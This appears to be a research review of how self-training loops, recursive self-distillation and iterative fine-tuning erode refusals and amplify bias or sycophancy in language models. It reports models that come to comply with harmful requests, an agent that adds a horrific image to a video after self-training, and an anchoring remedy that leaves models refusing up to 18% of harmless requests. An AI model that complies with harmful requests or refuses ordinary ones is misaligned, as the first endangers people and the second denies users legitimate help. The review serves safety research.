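All 14 scores fell. Some of the drops could be noise, since 4.5 points on HarmBench is only 18 of its 400 requests. The drops of about 6 to 9 points on SALAD-Bench are less likely to be noise, because it has more than 21,000 questions. The models lost nearly all their refusals to write malicious programs, perhaps because those requests look most like the coding tasks the models had trained on. When Shao, Ren and colleagues repeated the training on the 7B models and tested them every ten steps, safety declined gradually over 200 steps.

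SEAgent, an agent that operates a computer, also became less safe, completing 39.5% of unsafe tasks before self-training and 55.3% afterwards. Part of this increase may reflect greater skill, because its success rate on ordinary tasks in one code editor rose from 13.0% to 40.5%. But it also attempted unsafe tasks more often in most categories. For example, before self-training it refused to add a horrific picture to a video to startle viewers on social media, but afterwards it edited the video as asked.

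To find the cause, Shao, Ren and colleagues examined the data that Absolute Zero had generated for the 7B Coder model, and found only harmless coding tasks. They then fine-tuned the original model on the correctly solved problems from the whole run, using ordinary supervised training. This lowered the safe rate on HarmBench from 70.5% to 52.25%, whereas reinforcement learning had lowered it to 63.5%.

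They conclude that the pressure to optimise for the task probably matters more than the data. The experiment shows that a model can become less safe after a single fine-tuning run on a fixed set of harmless problems, without repeated rounds of training. It is weaker evidence that reinforcement learning is safer than supervised training, because supervised training may just have moved the model further from its starting point.

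DPO training on 1,000 pairs of safe and unsafe answers raised the self-trained 7B base model's safe rate on HarmBench from 59.5% to 62.75%, compared with 64.0% before self-training. This recovered most of the loss, but the loss was small and the repair depended on outside data.

### Holding the refusal features in place

Liu, Fu and Ho (2026), in *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, found much larger losses in models that started with nearly perfect refusal rates. They trained small instruction-tuned models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families for 500 steps, using both Absolute Zero and EVOL-RL, a self-training method for mathematics. Refusal rates on 520 harmful requests fell from 96–99% to about 70–75%, dropping 15 to 20 points in the first 200 steps.

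Their remedy limits changes to the parts of the network that seem to produce refusals. They used transcoders, which break a network's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They selected the features that contributed most to refusals across three sets of harmful prompts. These "safety circuits" made up less than 2% of all features.

Switching off the circuit in the Llama model reduced refusals from 96.2% to 48.7%, while changing an equal number of random features had no consistent effect. The circuit is therefore important, but about half of the refusals remained without it.

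During self-training, the model then maximises

$$L_{\text{task}}(\theta)\;-\;\lambda\,L_{\text{anchor}}(\theta),$$

where $L_{\text{anchor}}$ is the KL divergence between the circuit's activity in the original model and in the current one, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Unlike an ordinary KL penalty, this one leaves more than 98% of the features free to change.

With the penalty, the refusal rate stayed above 95%. On Gemma-2-9B, the largest model tested, the refusal rate after training was 98.5% with the penalty and 69.9% without it. The capability scores were almost identical, at 64.6 and 64.7. A separate reward model that penalised unsafe answers was less effective at preserving refusals and reduced the gains on the task.

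The main drawback is that the model refuses more harmless requests. It refused up to 18% of them at $\lambda=0.8$, the value Liu, Fu and Ho recommend, and more at higher values. Elsewhere they say they used 0.1 for their main results, but when they tested different values, the model refused only about 90% of harmful requests at 0.5, so 0.8 seems necessary. A model that refuses that many harmless requests has kept its tendency to refuse better than its judgement about when to refuse. The method also requires transcoders for the model it is applied to.

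They prove that if $L_{\text{anchor}}$ is at most $\varepsilon$, the average probability of refusing a harmful request changes by at most $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ for some constant $C$. The proof assumes that refusals depend almost entirely on the circuit, which doesn't fit well with the finding that half of the refusals remained when the circuit was off.

### Progressive misalignment

In October 2026, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang reported the largest loss of refusals, in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*. They trained models on the models' own answers to harmful prompts. The answers were all safe at the start, but the models ended up complying with almost every harmful request.

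Self-distillation uses one model as both teacher and student. The teacher sees a prompt with some extra text, such as feedback or an instruction, and the student sees only the prompt. Training moves the student's probabilities for each next token towards the teacher's, so the model learns to behave as though it had seen the extra text. In recursive self-distillation, the updated student becomes the next teacher. Abdel Sadek's team updated the teacher after every training step, so each step was a very small round.

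This is a simple form of amplification and distillation that uses extra text instead of extra computation. Unlike the other loops, it has no filter to choose among answers, so the extra text alone determines the direction of training.

The team used 20 harmful prompts. The text added to them was harmless and had nothing to do with whether the model should comply. One version added a word of praise, and another added a remark about an animal. Before training, the added text either made no difference or made the models more likely to refuse.

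They then tested the models on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests, none of which appeared in training. With the word of praise, compliance rose from 26% to 94% in Phi-4 14B and from 31% to 97% in Qwen3 14B. In these runs the teacher wrote the answers used for training. When the student wrote them, compliance rose less, to between 47% and 57%. The irrelevant remark also raised compliance in Phi-4, to as much as 89%.

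These figures come from near the worst point of each run. The models eventually produced nonsense if training continued, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues excluded versions whose answers were nonsense more than 5% of the time. Of the rest, they reported the version with the highest combined harm scores on a separate set of questions. The results show how far refusals can fall while the model still writes coherently, but a developer who stopped training at an arbitrary point might see a smaller change.

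In a more realistic version, the feedback came from another model playing an encouraging user who accepted refusals and never pushed for an answer. Compliance in Qwen3 still rose from 31% to as much as 64%. In one variant, the simulated user reacted positively to whatever the model wrote, so it praised refusals at first and then praised compliance once the model started to comply.

### Controls for progressive misalignment

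The most informative control froze the teacher, so the student kept learning from the original model's answers to the same 20 prompts. Compliance did not rise, and ordinary fine-tuning on those answers lowered it slightly. The prompts and the original answers were therefore not enough to cause the failure, which also required the teacher to change.

A toy calculation shows why a changing teacher can matter so much. Suppose the extra text multiplies the odds of a certain kind of opening by 1.5, and the student learns this perfectly. A frozen teacher raises the odds once, after which the student has nothing more to learn, but a changing teacher raises them again every round. An opening with a 1% chance would reach 1.5% with a frozen teacher, but with a changing one it would reach 7% after five rounds, 37% after ten and 82% after fifteen.

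The calculation explains how a small push can grow, but not why it leads to compliance, since the extra text didn't make the original models more compliant. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that the trained model differed from the original mostly in the first few tokens of its answers. They hypothesize that the praise first makes stock apologies less common and other safe openings more common, and that later versions continue from those openings less safely. Nobody has tested this sequence directly.

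Whether recursion weakens refusals also depends on the content of the extra text the teacher sees. When that text included a request not to help, compliance fell or stayed about the same.

The evidence on harmless prompts is mixed. In preliminary trials, training on random harmless prompts did not cause misalignment. The team then searched for harmless prompts whose training updates would make compliance more likely. The next table compares the results when the extra text was praise and the teacher wrote the answers.

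| Compliance on SORRY-Bench (%) | Qwen3 14B | Phi-4 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31 | 26 |
| Harmful prompts only | 97 | 94 |
| Half harmful, half random harmless | 84 | 94 |
| One quarter harmful, three quarters random harmless | 72 | 90 |
| Harmless prompts that the search rated most risky | 83 | 70 |
| Harmless prompts that the search rated safest | 28 | 55 |

The search shows that harmful prompts aren't necessary, but it doesn't show how often this would happen by accident, because it selected prompts for this effect. It also used answers from a model that was already misaligned. The last row is more worrying for Phi-4, since compliance doubled on prompts chosen to be safe. This is hard to reconcile with the preliminary trials, so the claim that random harmless prompts are safe needs a more thorough test.

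Compliance also doesn't measure how much harm an answer could do. On StrongREJECT, a benchmark that scores the harmfulness of answers, the Qwen3 and Phi-4 models trained on the riskiest harmless prompts averaged only 24% and 21%, so many of their answers were probably compliant without being very harmful. Some models trained on a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts scored above 50%.

Across six Qwen3 models, the increase in compliance grew steadily with model size, from slightly below zero at 0.6B to 64 points at 32B. Abdel Sadek's team suggests that larger models respond more strongly to added text, which gives the student more to learn in each round. Smaller models also complied more often to begin with and so had less room to get worse. This result is a reason not to assume that size protects against every failure, although Zhang suggested that larger models would be safer in constitutional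 self-training.

The models kept their general abilities. Their scores on GSM8K and on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, did not fall.

### Social bias and other traits

Developers deliberately train refusals into a model, whereas social bias mostly comes from its training text, so a self-training loop could affect the two differently. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) studied gender bias over five rounds of unfiltered self-training. They first trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on about 28,000 human-written biographies, spread evenly over 28 professions. They then had the model write new biographies, trained it on them, and repeated the process.

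To measure bias, they gave the model real biographies and had it choose between the person's profession and a similar one, such as nurse and physician. For each profession $c$, they calculated

$$\mathrm{gap}_c = P(\text{correct}\mid c,\text{man})-P(\text{correct}\mid c,\text{woman}).$$

The overall score combines the squares of these gaps, so it rises whichever sex the model favours. The experiments compared loops that kept training the same model with loops that restarted from an earlier model each round. They also varied whether the model completed the opening of a real biography or wrote a new one after seeing three examples.

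| Overall gender gap | Human text only | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completing real openings, same model continued | 13.2 | 15.8 | 15.4 | 15.9 | 20.4 | 19.4 |
| Completing real openings, restarted each round | 13.2 | 17.5 | 17.4 | 14.2 | 18.3 | 17.9 |
| Writing from examples, same model continued | 13.2 | 16.4 | 18.8 | 15.6 | 13.9 | 13.5 |
| Writing from examples, restarted each round | 13.2 | 16.4 | 16.4 | 18.2 | 19.7 | 18.9 |

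The gap widened in the first round of all four loops. In the first loop, the model increasingly favoured women when identifying nurses and men when identifying professors, which suggests that it was exaggerating existing associations. Later rounds were less consistent. Much of the increase came in round 1, and in the third loop the gap was almost the same size at the end as at the start.

Proskurina and colleagues conclude that restarting partly reduces the problem. This was true when the model completed real openings, but when the model wrote from examples, restarting led to a larger final gap. The restarted model still trains on text from the previous round's model, so bias can pass from one model to the next through the data.

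They also argue that bias appears before other signs of collapse. The first round supports this, since the gap in the first loop grew by 2.7 points while accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, barely changed. But by round 5, MMLU accuracy had dropped from 42% to 32% in that loop and to 25% in the third, about the level of guessing. Other measures of bias also gave conflicting results. One score doubled in the first loop, while the model's preference for stereotyped sentences ended slightly below its starting level. The study is reasonable evidence that self-training can increase bias in a small model, but weaker evidence that the bias grows steadily.

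Drift can also make a model's outputs less toxic or more politically neutral. In *Data Feedback Loops* (2022), GPT-2 became less toxic over repeated rounds when it generated text with beam search, because its most probable continuations were less toxic than the original data. In *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* (2025), successive models trained on generated political tweets produced increasingly neutral tweets.

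*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) provides the main evidence against the idea that any trait grows once it enters a self-training loop. The researchers gave models one of seven traits, including sycophancy, misanthropy and superstitious optimism, and then trained each generation on text from the one before. GPT-4o-mini rated the strength of the trait from 1 to 100. The researchers counted a rise of at least 15 points in the fourth round or later as amplification.

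With ordinary fine-tuning, traits mostly stayed the same or faded. When the models trained on free-form documents, only 12 of 270 runs showed amplification. When they trained on chat answers, some traits did grow, but the effect did not replicate reliably. In ten reruns with new random seeds, sycophancy grew in five and optimism in none. Amplified traits also tended to come with incoherent text, such as replies made up almost entirely of lucky emojis.

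The results were different with DPO, where Roe and colleagues treated the newest model's answers as preferred and the original model's as rejected in each round. Traits grew reliably when training continued from the newest model, often while the answers stayed fairly coherent. Restarting from the original model each round mostly prevented this growth. In the one case where a trait still grew, it stopped growing after the second round.

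The difference makes sense because fine-tuning trains the next model to copy the current one, while this form of DPO trains it to move further from the original each time. The rule for choosing pairs deliberately favours newer answers, but a developer could create similar pressure by repeatedly training on feedback from users who prefer flattery. The experiments used small datasets and only 12 test questions per trait, so subtler drift could have gone undetected. Roe's team also cite an earlier study in which a political bias did grow as GPT-2 was trained repeatedly on its own documents.

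### Forgetting or compounding

Refusals may disappear because further training on almost any task can overwrite safety training, which is a simpler explanation than drift across rounds. Earlier research suggests that safety training is easily overwritten because it is shallow and mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer. On this explanation, a self-improvement loop weakens refusals only because it involves a lot of training.

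If forgetting is the main cause, training once on fixed data should do about as much damage as a self-training loop. It should do less if drift compounds as each new model trains on the previous model's outputs.

Forgetting fits the experiments on code and mathematics better. In the Absolute Zero experiment, supervised training on a fixed set of solved problems did more damage than the loop. In the experiments by Liu, Fu and Ho, the loss of refusals also slowed as training continued. Gemma-2-2B lost about a quarter of its refusals in the first 500 steps, but in a separate run it still refused 61% of harmful requests after 5,000 steps. If every further 500 steps had removed the same proportion, fewer than 7% of its refusals would have remained. The slowdown isn't decisive evidence of forgetting, because any kind of drift would slow down if the training had little left to change.

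Forgetting alone can't explain progressive misalignment. The frozen teacher and the changing teacher started with the same model and prompts, but only the changing one increased compliance. Scores on mathematics and instruction following also stayed the same, which rules out a general loss of ability. Shallow safety training probably still contributes, since the changes were mostly in the first few tokens, where a small shift can remove a refusal.

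A model can also refuse less without forgetting anything. Shao, Ren and colleagues had an agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B write down strategies from earlier programming tasks, then placed these notes in its prompt. The agent's refusal rate on malicious coding requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, although its weights had not changed. Telling the agent to treat the notes only as a reference raised the rate to 66.9%. Text about completing tasks can evidently weaken refusals by itself, and self-distillation could then make the effect permanent.

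A better test for the code and mathematics loops would compare two runs with the same training method and number of steps. In one, the current model would write the tasks and answers, and in the other, a frozen copy of the original model would write them. The supervised experiment comes close, but it changed the training method, and its problems came from models at every stage of the loop.

The best remedy depends on the cause. If the model has forgotten its safety training, developers can add safety examples during or after self-training, which partly repaired the 7B model. If drift compounds, freezing the teacher is a more direct solution, but it prevents later rounds from building on earlier gains.
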